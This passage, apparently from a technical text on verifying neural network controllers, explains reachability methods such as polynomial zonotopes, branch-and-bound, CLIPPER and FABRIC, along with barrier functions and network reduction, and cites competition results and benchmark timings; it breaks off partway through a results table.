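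Polynomial zonotopes extend the zonotope by letting generators share products of weights. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give this example in the plane:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁,

where α₁, α₂ and β₁ range from −1 to 1. The product α₁³α₂ bends the edges of the set. The weight β₁ appears in only one generator and can therefore represent an independent error. Affine layers multiply the centre and all generators by the weights, as with an ordinary zonotope.

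For an unstable ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues use the parabola u(z − l)²/(u − l)², which is the same curve as above when the range is [−1, 1], and add an interval for the error. The parabola fits well when l and u are about equally far from zero and less well otherwise. For sigmoid and tanh neurons, they usually got better results by fitting a parabola to ten sample points. They then bounded its distance from the true function to keep the result sound.

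Neither Taylor models nor polynomial zonotopes scale well to many inputs. A Taylor model over 784 pixels needs 308,505 terms per neuron for a full polynomial of degree two. In a polynomial zonotope, squaring multiplies the number of generators at every layer. Starting from 100 independent weights, the set can grow to 5,150 terms after one layer of parabolas and about 4.6 million after two, not counting error terms. Both representations work best with a few inputs and a plant that bends the set. Taylor models also record how each state depends on the starting state ("Following the closed loop over many states and time steps").

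### The representations compared

| Representation | Affine layer | Unstable ReLU | What drives the cost | Range of y (true range [0, 1]) | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | Exact | Band, one new generator | Generators × layer width | [0, 1.5] | A quick first run with a moderate number of inputs |
| Linear bounds | Exact | One line above, one below | Number of outputs, and bounds on hidden neurons | [0, 1] with the best slope | Many inputs, few outputs, wide layers |
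| Star set | Exact | Triangle, or an exact cut | Linear programs for each neuron | [0, 1] | Small or medium ReLU networks |
| Hybrid zonotope | Exact | Exact, one binary generator | Mixed-integer programs | [0, 1] | Around 100 neurons and a need for exact sets |
| Taylor model | Exact for the polynomial, remainder kept as a matrix product | Polynomial plus interval | Inputs and polynomial degree | [0, 1.25] with degree two | Few inputs, smooth neurons, nonlinear plant |
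| Polynomial zonotope | Exact | Parabola plus interval | Terms multiply at each layer | [0, 1.25] with degree two | Few inputs, strongly curved sets |

The ranges come from a network with one unstable neuron, so they show how each method works, but not how tight its ranges will be on a real controller.

### Generator reduction

A tool that reaches its limit on generators can replace many small ones with a box. It adds up the absolute values of their entries in each coordinate and uses the sums as the half-widths of the box. The new set contains the old one, so the method remains sound. It is also fast because it reads each discarded generator only once.

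Replacing generators with a box preserves the range of each coordinate but can loosen the bounds after the next layer. For example, the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.04) have a box with half-widths 0.16 and 0.14. If the next layer computes the difference of the two coordinates, the original generators contribute 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 to the half-width of the result, while the box contributes 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30, fifteen times as much. Generators that are nearly parallel to an axis lose the least, so they should go into the box first.

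A box still needs one generator per coordinate, so reducing the number of generators helps less in a wide network. In the layer with 32,768 neurons and 35,840 generators, replacing all the generators with one box would leave 32,768, only 9 per cent fewer, and would lose all the relations between neurons. Reduction helps far more in a narrow network that runs for many steps. If the quadrotor's 9,612 generators reach a layer of 64 neurons, a tool can keep the 64 most important and replace the rest with a box, leaving 128. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reducing a polynomial zonotope after each layer, and suggest switching to a linear approximation of the ReLU because it doesn't multiply the terms.

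### Branch-and-bound on neurons

When the bounds are too loose to prove or disprove a property, a tool can split an unstable neuron by making two copies of the problem, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The neuron is stable in both. The tool computes bounds for each copy, discards the copies where it has proved the property, and splits another neuron in the rest. Unlike generator reduction, splitting loses no precision. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it always proves or disproves the property for a ReLU network, but k unstable neurons may lead to 2ᵏ copies.

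The inputs that satisfy z ≤ 0 usually don't form a box, so the backward pass needs another way to use the condition. β-CROWN adds it as a penalty. In the small network, the copy with x ≤ 0 has h₂ = 0 and y = x + 1. Maximizing x + 1 over the full box from −1 to 1 would give an upper bound of 2. Where x ≤ 0, the term −βx is never negative for β ≥ 0, so y ≤ x + 1 − βx. With β = 1, the bound over the full box is 1, which is the true maximum for this copy. β-CROWN can tune β and the slopes together by gradient descent, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each copy. It can also process thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

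*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gives a rough measure of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN, which combines the same kind of bounds with branch-and-bound, proved all 139. On a malware classifier, however, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121, so some networks hardly need splitting.

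Neuron splitting is most useful when there are many inputs, because the number of copies depends on the unstable neurons, not on the input dimension. With few inputs, splitting the input box is often better, since one split can make many neurons stable. The zonotope-based tool PyRAT follows this rule, splitting inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### Using several processors

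Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two methods used to train large models so that one verification problem can use the memory of several GPUs. They tested both methods on two 48 GB GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculation between two GPUs. Each holds half of a layer's weights and half of the coefficient rows, computes its part, and adds its result to the other's. The largest test had a single hidden layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, or about 1.07 billion weights. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. The test shows that the method saves memory, but not that it can handle a network too large for one GPU, because this problem already fitted on one.

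The saving makes the bounds less precise in deeper networks, because the implementation uses intervals to bound neurons inside the divided layers to avoid constant communication. The bounds almost matched those from a single GPU on a two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and 792 on a six-layer one. They remained sound, though the six-layer bounds are probably too loose to prove much.

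Sharding divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs the layer, and deletes that half afterwards. The arithmetic is the same as on one GPU, and the bounds are bit-for-bit identical. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons.

Sharding saved no memory with branch-and-bound. A network with six layers of 256 neurons has about 1.5 MB of weights, but a run that handled 49,888 subproblems used about 1.5 GB, almost all of it for the slopes α. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. They report no gain in speed from either method. To increase speed, they suggest giving each GPU different parts of the input region to check independently.

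### What tools solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify a single pass through a network. Each task has a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of tasks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and branch-and-bound.

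The largest network by number of parameters was VGG-16, an image classifier. Two other sets of tasks used much smaller image classifiers:

| Image network | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

All 18 results for VGG-16 are proofs, but the properties allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, so not all of them involve 150,528 varying inputs. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks leave out images that plain CROWN could verify, so success rates are lower than they would be on a random sample. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the best tool solved 38 of 60 tasks on a set of smaller image classifiers chosen to be hard.

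The control tasks are much smaller, and tools solved all of them. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Their 186 tasks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved every one within a limit of 116 seconds. Another group of tasks, cersyve, covers control problems with two to six states. It combines the plant, the controller and a safety certificate in one network, so a single pass can check that one step from anywhere in a safe set stays inside that set. LSNC-ReLU checks the stability of a small quadrotor model in a similar way, using a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The quadrotor model is a neural network that approximates the real equations of motion, so the proof applies to the approximation.

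None of these results follows a set of states through many steps of a closed loop, so they don't rule out failures like the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the early ACAS Xu networks.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with real numbers. The controller's code uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation, so a property proved for real arithmetic can be false for the code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example using the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

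The order of operations matters too. Because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently, two libraries may compute slightly different outputs from the same weights. Manino and colleagues note that such differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. Rounding bounds outwards, as PyRAT can, protects against errors in the verifier's arithmetic, but the controller's code may still perform its operations in a different order or at lower precision.

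One remedy is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The programs ranged from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they can't handle the largest networks in the test, and VGG-16 is about 800 times larger than those.

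The same problem arises when VNN-COMP checks counterexamples. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

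The practical way to account for rounding in a controller is to prove its bounds with a margin. If the code's output can differ from the real-valued network's by at most δ, proving y ≤ 1.2 − δ for the network ensures y ≤ 1.2 for the code. In a closed loop, the analysis has to widen the set of possible commands by δ at every step, because each rounding error also changes the next state. The bound δ must itself be proved. Comparing the two outputs on test inputs gives only an estimate, because the largest difference may occur on an untested input.

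## Following the closed loop over many states and time steps

Bounds on one pass through a network show which commands the controller can give from a set of states. A closed-loop analysis must also compute where those commands take the plant, then repeat both steps from the new set of states until the last time step.

### One step at a time

Everett and colleagues set out the basic procedure in 2021 for plants with linear motion, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. Each time step has four stages:

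1. Take the current set of states and add the largest possible sensor error. This gives the set of inputs that the network could read.
2. Use linear bound propagation to find two linear functions of those inputs for each command, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it.
3. Substitute these functions into the plant's equation. The upper bound on a state uses the upper function if a larger command raises that state, and the lower function if it reduces it.
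4. Maximise and minimise each state over the current set, allowing for the worst disturbance. The resulting box is the set for the next step.

The substitution in stage 3 keeps the relation between state and command. In the earlier example, the plant is x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is u = −0.5x. If x ranges over [−1, 1], the substitution gives the true next range, [−0.5, 0.5], while treating state and command as independent boxes gives [−1.5, 1.5].

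With a real network, the two linear functions that bound its output differ. If they are −0.5x − 0.1 and −0.5x + 0.1, substitution gives [−0.6, 0.6], and using independent boxes for the state and the output gives [−1.6, 1.6]. The gap between the functions adds 0.1 to the half-width under either method, and the boxes add another 1 because they lose the relation between state and output.

Everett and colleagues measured this loss on a plant with two states, position and velocity, and a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons. They calculated the error by dividing the area of each computed set by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, then subtracting one. Their method is Reach-LP. The earlier Reach-SDP method solves semidefinite programs, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation.

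| Method | State and command | Start set | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, then the plant | Independent | Whole | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | Related | Whole | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | Related | 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Related | Whole | 42.6 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | Related | 16 cells | 670 | 12 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same kind of bounds on the network, so the 400-fold difference in error comes from keeping the relation, which took no extra time. Splitting the start set into 16 cells made Reach-LP tighter than the unsplit Reach-SDP in less than a hundredth of the time. Even so, an error of 34 means the computed box has 35 times the area of the simulated one, or about six times the width in each coordinate.

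The 16 cells form a uniform grid. Everett and colleagues also describe a scheme that places cuts where they help most. It simulates the system from random starting states, finds the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the simulated states, cuts that cell in half, and repeats.

Actuators have limits, which the linear bounds on a network may exceed. If a command has to stay between a and b, two extra ReLUs at the end of the network can enforce this, because

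b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(u − a))

equals a when u is below a, b when u is above b, and u in between. The verifier has to enclose these ReLUs like any others, so they can loosen the bounds.

### The 270-state experiment

The largest plant that Everett and colleagues analysed is a linear model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 states and three commands. They trained a network to imitate an existing controller and computed reachable sets for all 270 states in about 25 seconds on an eight-core desktop computer. This takes little arithmetic because each bound on a next state is a linear function with 270 coefficients, and one sum gives its largest value over a box. The upper and lower bounds for all the states have 145,800 coefficients per step.

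Everett and colleagues report the running time of this experiment, but not the size of the network, the number of steps or the tightness of the sets, and they checked no safety property. Splitting reduced the error on the two-state plant from 1,590 to 34, but it can't do the same here if all the states vary, because halving the range of each state once gives 2²⁷⁰ boxes. The experiment shows that analyzing 270 linear states is feasible, but not that the resulting sets are narrow enough to prove anything.

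Nonlinear motion is harder because the largest value over a box no longer has a simple formula. For plants with polynomial equations, Everett and colleagues replace products of states with new variables and solve a semidefinite program. When they tested this on an oscillator with two states, the sets were looser than those for their linear plants.

### Treating the whole run as one graph

Enclosing the set in a new box at every step loses the relations between states, even if the analysis keeps their relation to the command within each step. If a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times its original width. This is the wrapping effect again, and Everett and colleagues suggested computing several steps at once to reduce it.

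RAIL and CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in 2026, do this for nonlinear plants. They chain a copy of the controller and a copy of the plant for each time step, so a 50-step run becomes a single, very deep computation graph. Its inputs are the starting state and the disturbance at each step. A backward pass through this graph bounds a late state in terms of the starting state, with no box in between.

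Verifiers have ready-made linear bounds for ReLU, tanh and other standard operations, but not for a term such as speed × cos(heading) in a vehicle's equations. To bound such a term, RAIL places a grid over the range of its states and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. Linear interpolation between these values gives a lower and an upper surface that enclose the true function. RAIL then replaces each surface with a single plane. For any slope a, the lower plane is a·x + b, where b is the smallest value of L(p) − a·p over the grid points p, and L(p) is the stored lower value. This plane lies on or below the lower surface at every grid point, and therefore also between grid points, where the surface is linear. Since every slope gives a valid plane, RAIL can tune the slopes by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

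For example, suppose the tool bounds x² on [−1, 1] with grid points at −1, 0 and 1. The upper values are 1, 0 and 1, and the lower values are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. The best pair of parallel lines is flat and gives −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a band 1.25 thick. If the tool splits the range at 0, it can use slope 1 on the right half, which gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, a band only 0.25 thick. The left half is the mirror image.

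CLIPPER is a branch-and-bound algorithm for choosing where to make such cuts. It can split an unstable neuron or the range of a state at any time step. It chooses among splits by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the final bound. Splitting a state's range at step 20, for example, tightens every plant term that uses the state at that step and narrows the inputs to that step's copy of the controller.

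A full backward pass over every step would take a lot of computation, so CLIPPER first computes a box for each step. These boxes are required anyway, because each plane and neuron bound is valid only over a known range. If the boxes prove the property, the analysis is finished. Otherwise, CLIPPER uses the backward pass to tighten the bounds at the steps where the check failed.

### How far CLIPPER gets

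Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. They replaced the differential equations with the step-by-step approximation described earlier and ran five other tools on the same approximation. The specification holds in eight of the problems, and the table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove this for each one. OvertPoly is an older tool that encodes the plant and the network together as a mixed-integer linear program.

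| Problem | States | Hidden neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 |
| Unicycle (a simple car model) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 | No proof | Unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865 | 265 | Unsupported |
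| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | Unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | No proof | No proof | Unsupported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, one more than CORA. Its clearest gain is over OvertPoly, which uses the same grid-based description of the plant but accepts only ReLU controllers. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because these plants rotate the set as the vehicle turns, and CORA's zonotopes can follow that rotation better than CLIPPER's boxes.

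The plant caused most of the difficulty in these problems. In CLIPPER's initial pass over the unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable, and on all twelve problems the algorithm always split states rather than neurons. A smaller controller would therefore help little here. CLIPPER was built partly to handle controllers with many unstable neurons, and these results test that ability only weakly.

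Splitting the set of states partway through the run helped a little. With the same number of pieces, it gave final sets with 1.4 times less volume on the unicycle and 1.7 times less on attitude control than splitting only the start set. If that reduction is spread evenly over the four or six states, each side of the box is about 8 per cent shorter. RAIL's single planes are faster but less precise than breaking the unicycle's terms into standard operations and bounding each one, which gave a set with 3.3 times less volume at step 15 but took seven times as long.

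The competition mainly uses continuous-time plants. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA and CROWN-Reach verified one of these, the quadrotor, in 2026. With twelve states, it is the largest plant in the competition to have been verified. CLIPPER computed sets for the airplane, which also has twelve states, in 14.6 seconds, so twelve states alone are not too many for CLIPPER.

### Meeting in the middle

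The last steps of a long run are often the hardest, because the set has had the most time to grow. A tool can avoid computing them forwards by also working backwards from the goal or the unsafe region, then comparing the forward and backward results. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*.

Disturbances make it necessary to compute two kinds of backward set, one of states from which the system is certain to be in the goal and one of states from which it may be. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e has a disturbance e between −0.01 and 0.01 and a goal between −0.1 and 0.1. From any state within 0.34 of zero, the system is certain to be in the goal two steps later. From states between 0.34 and 0.46 away from zero, it may be, depending on the disturbances. From states farther away, it can't be. If the start set is [−1, 1],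 two forward steps give the range [−0.265, 0.265], which lies inside [−0.34, 0.34]. Every run is therefore in the goal at step 4, and the tool never computes the forward sets for steps 3 and 4.

For a goal, FABRIC computes a set that may omit some states that are certain to reach it but must not include any others. For an unsafe region, the set must include every state that might reach the region, and it may also include some that can't. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe region and the last of them contains no state that might reach that region in the remaining steps.

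A ReLU output of zero could come from any negative input, so a tool can't simply run the network in reverse. FABRIC instead finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state lies in the target, solving a mixed-integer linear program for each bound. The first search covers the plant's whole operating range, over which the approximations of the plant are poor, so FABRIC repeats the search inside the box it has just found, up to ten times. After five backward steps on a six-state attitude controller, the box filled 4 per cent of the operating range without this refinement and 0.02 per cent with it. The box from an earlier method, HyBReach-MILP, filled 63 per cent.

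To find states that are certain to reach the goal, FABRIC samples points from this outer box and keeps those whose next state is sure to land in the target. It fits a large box among them, then runs a forward analysis from the whole box to confirm that every state in it reaches the target. The confirmed set is sound because this analysis covers the whole box, not just the samples. The method is slow when there are many state variables. On the attitude controller, the best of three variants took about an hour and a half for five time steps and found a set with less than a thousandth of the goal's volume.

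The tests compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone. One forward analysis checks both the goal and the unsafe region, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. The times below are in seconds and are for the largest controller on each plant.

| Plant | States | Hidden neurons | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 600 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
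| Unicycle | 4 | 1,000 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 384 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

On the unicycle, FABRIC took about a quarter of the time to check both properties, although it replaced only three of the 50 steps. This suggests that those three steps accounted for most of the forward computation time. On the attitude controller, it took twice as long in total but was faster when checking only the unsafe region. An engineer who only has to rule out collisions can skip the slow search for states that are certain to reach a goal. Users still have to choose by hand where the two analyses meet.

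### Proving safety without following the run

A barrier function removes the need to follow the system step by step. This function, B, assigns a number to each state and is negative on every unsafe state. If B can't fall below zero once it is zero or higher, a system that starts where B ≥ 0 stays safe forever.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* by Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checks barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. The plant must have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, so the command u enters linearly. At every state where B ≥ 0, the condition is

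∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B and α is a positive constant. The first two terms are the rate of change of B under the best command the actuators allow. The third lets B fall while it is well above zero, but not once it reaches zero.

To check the condition everywhere, Vertovec and colleagues cut the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. In each simplex they proceed as follows:

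1. Bound B by linear functions. If B is negative throughout a simplex, the condition doesn't apply there.
2. Bound the gradient of B. By the chain rule it is a product of one matrix per layer, so the method needs linear bounds on products. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. The right-hand side is linear in p and q.
3. Replace f and g with their tangents plus a proven error bound.
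4. Combine everything into one linear function that never exceeds the left-hand side of the condition. Its minimum over a simplex is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.

If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the simplex across its longest edge and tries again. It also uses the opposite bounds to look for states where the condition certainly fails.

The method verified all six barrier functions tested. The largest had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 tanh neurons. dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on the two problems it finished, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method. dReal ran out of time on two others, and the comparison doesn't cover the remaining two.

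The progress is in network size, since the plants had at most four states. The hardest problem took 36 minutes and required about three million simplices. Plants with more states would need far more simplices, because the standard way of dividing an n-dimensional box produces n! of them. The quadrotor, with twelve states, would need about 479 million before any refinement.

The designer has to supply the barrier function, and training one is partly trial and error. The region where B ≥ 0 must also contain the start set. The condition only requires that some safe command exists, and a given controller may not choose it. For example, if the plant is ẋ = u with commands between −1 and 1 and the safe range is |x| ≤ 1, then B = 1 − x² is valid because the actuator can always push the state back towards zero. But a controller that outputs u = 0.5x pushes the state outwards until it leaves the safe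 range. To cover a particular controller, the designer can put its command into the condition in place of the maximum, which adds a second network to bound. Alternatively, a program called a safety filter can replace any command that violates the condition. The theorem also assumes continuous control, so a controller that holds each command for 0.1 seconds needs an extra margin.

### Controllers with built-in bounds

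A designer can also choose a network whose output can be bounded without placing bands or lines around its neurons. If every weight is zero or positive and the activation function is increasing, raising an input can never lower the output. The output over a box of inputs is therefore smallest at the lowest corner and largest at the highest, so running the network at those two corners gives the exact range. If an input should lower the output, the designer can reverse its sign before it enters the network. This suits a braking controller that should brake harder as speed rises and more gently as the gap grows.

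Many controllers have inputs that raise the output in some situations and lower it in others. A mixed-monotone network can represent these, for example as a difference a(x) − b(x) of two networks that both increase with every input. If l and h are the lowest and highest corners of the box, the output lies between a(l) − b(h) and a(h) − b(l). These bounds are sound without any relaxation, but they can be loose. The small network from the first section has this form, with a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x). The formula gives [−1, 2], the same as interval arithmetic, while the true range is [0, 1].

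Exact bounds on the command don't preserve its relation to the state either. For the plant x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x and x in [−1, 1], adding the exact ranges of x and u still gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The designer has to make the whole loop monotone. This loop is monotone if the command never rises with x and never falls faster than x rises, because x + u then never falls as x rises. Evaluating the loop at −1 and 1 then gives the true range, [−0.5, 0.5].

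If increasing any current state always moves a given next state in the same direction throughout the box, then 2n evaluations of the loop give the smallest possible box around the next set, where n is the number of states. A plant with 270 states needs 540 evaluations per step. The box still loses the relations between states, so it widens at every step if the plant rotates its state. Finding the directions also requires the plant's equations as well as the network's weights, and training the controller can't change how the plant's own states affect one another.

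## Merging neurons to shrink the controller

If wide layers appear to be the bottleneck in a trial run, the engineer can analyse a smaller network in place of the controller. The real system still runs the original controller, so a proof about the smaller network is useful only if its conclusion also holds for the original.

### Why compression alone proves nothing

Engineers have long compressed networks to save memory and power. Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that seem to contribute least, and distillation trains a small network to copy a large one (see "Controllers that read cameras or lidar"). Engineers usually check the smaller network by comparing its accuracy with the original's on test inputs, but this does not show how the two compare on inputs that were not tested.

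Suppose a controller takes one input x between −1 and 1, and the neuron ReLU(100x − 99) feeds into its command with weight 1. The neuron outputs zero until x reaches 0.99, then climbs to 1 at x = 1. It is active on only 0.5 per cent of the input range, so 100 random samples have a 61 per cent chance of missing that region. If we delete the neuron because it was off in every sample, the command changes by up to 1 when x is above 0.99, and a proof about the smaller controller doesn't cover the original on those inputs.

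Compression of this kind is still useful when errors are easy to catch later. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) removes neurons that are off for almost all sampled inputs and merges neurons that tend to switch on and off together. This cut the time needed to solve a chemical-process design problem by 40 to 50 per cent, with solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. An engineer can test a proposed design in the original model before using it, but a safety proof can't be checked this way because it covers infinitely many inputs.

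In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) tried to supply the missing error bound. They ran sample images through a digit classifier, recorded every neuron's output, and used k-means clustering to group neurons in the same layer with similar outputs. They kept one neuron from each group and added the others' outgoing weights to its own. For example, if two neurons with outgoing weights 2 and −1 both output roughly z, their joint contribution is about 2z − z = z, so the remaining neuron gets weight 1.

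On a network with six layers of 300 neurons, clustering removed 40 per cent of the neurons and accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent. Far fewer neurons could be removed if proofs on the smaller network were to transfer to the original. To transfer a proof, Ashok and colleagues widened the bounds in each layer by the largest distance between a neuron and the one that replaced it. With 14.7 per cent of the neurons removed, they proved 195 of 200 images in 36 minutes, compared with 197 in 48 minutes on the full network. With 19.4 per cent removed, the verifier still proved 196 images on the smaller network, but none of those proofs transferred because the widened bounds were too loose.

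Even the transferred proofs depend on distances measured at the sample images. Two neurons that agree on every sample may differ elsewhere. For example, ReLU(100x − 99) matches a neuron that is always off at every sample with x ≤ 0.99, but it outputs 1 at x = 1. For a controller, the bound has to hold for every state in the set.

### Removing stable neurons exactly

Some neurons can be removed without introducing any error. Over a given input set, a ReLU that is always off outputs zero, and one that is always on outputs its input unchanged. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) remove both kinds before verification.

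The paper's example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden ReLUs and two outputs. One ReLU is always off, so it can be removed. Three are always on, so their combined contribution is linear. They add x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second. Two new neurons can compute these expressions. The second expression is never below 3, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first can fall to −1, so the tool adds 1 before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards. The fifth neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some inputs and off for others, so it stays, and the layer now has three neurons instead of five.

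In general, the always-on neurons in a layer merge into at most as many neurons as the next layer has. The tool therefore starts at the last hidden layer, which feeds the few outputs, and works backwards. The quadrotor's controller has three outputs, so the always-on neurons in its last hidden layer would merge into at most three.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on twelve image classifiers, using CROWN to find the stable neurons. The networks became 10.6 times smaller on average. The largest went from 286,820 ReLUs to about 7,200 after 3.5 seconds of preparation, while a small, densely connected network only went from 1,536 to 992. Speed improved less than size. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster on average, 2.5 times faster on the largest network and 1.12 times faster on the small one. The smaller speedup makes sense because stable neurons need no bands or splitting, so removing them saves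 arithmetic but leaves the same unstable neurons to deal with.

The smaller network matches the original only on the input set used to find the stable neurons, and even there rounding can cause small differences. An exact analysis normally needs one on/off variable for each unstable neuron that remains, and *SART* (2026) describes a way to use fewer.

### Replacing neurons with intervals

Ladner and Althoff go further and delete neurons that still vary a little, for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Starting from a zonotope for the current layer, their algorithm repeats four steps:

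1. Enclose the zonotope in a box and use interval arithmetic to find an output range for every neuron in the next hidden layer.
2. Group the neurons whose whole range lies within a tolerance δ of some common value. For sigmoid neurons the natural values are 0 and 1, for tanh −1 and 1, and for ReLU 0. The algorithm can also use the centre of any neuron's range.
3. Delete the grouped neurons. Multiply each one's range by its outgoing weights and add the results to the biases of the following layer, which become intervals.
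4. Propagate the zonotope through the neurons that remain.

Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.98, 1.00] and [0.97, 0.99], and their outgoing weights to some later neuron are 2 and −1. Deleting them adds

2·[0.98, 1.00] − [0.97, 0.99] = [1.96, 2.00] + [−0.99, −0.97] = [0.97, 1.03]

to that neuron's bias. In other words, the bias rises by 1.00 with an error of ±0.03. The true contribution lies in this interval for every input in the set, so the result is sound.

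The interval treats the two neurons as independent. If they are 0.99 + 0.01ε and 0.98 + 0.01ε, they rise and fall together, and their joint contribution is 1.00 + 0.01ε. The true error is ±0.01, a third of the computed error.

The error from neuron merging depends only on the width of each neuron's output range and the size of its outgoing weights, so merged neurons don't need to have similar outputs. For the same range widths and outgoing weights, merging a neuron that stays near 0.3 with one that stays near 0.9 adds no more error than merging two that both stay near 1.

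Because the deletion comes before the zonotope reaches the layer, the tool never has to store a zonotope for the full layer. Take the earlier layer of 32,768 neurons, where the zonotope filled 9.4 GB. If a tenth of the neurons remain, all unstable, and the interval biases add one generator for each of them, the zonotope needs

3,277 × (3,072 + 3,277 + 3,277) × 8 bytes ≈ 0.25 GB.

The algorithm chooses the tolerance δ itself, using binary search to find a value that keeps a target share of the neurons. It starts with a small share and, if the proof fails, tries larger ones until it is back at the original network. Starting with too small a share therefore takes extra time but doesn't lose a proof that the full network would have given. For one difficult image of a handwritten 6, keeping 30 per cent of the neurons was enough for a proof.

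The results depend heavily on the network and the input set:

| Network | Conditions | Kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers with 2, 4 or 6 layers of 256 neurons | Pixels vary by 0.01, tolerance 0.01 | 5 to 15% of neurons | Not given |
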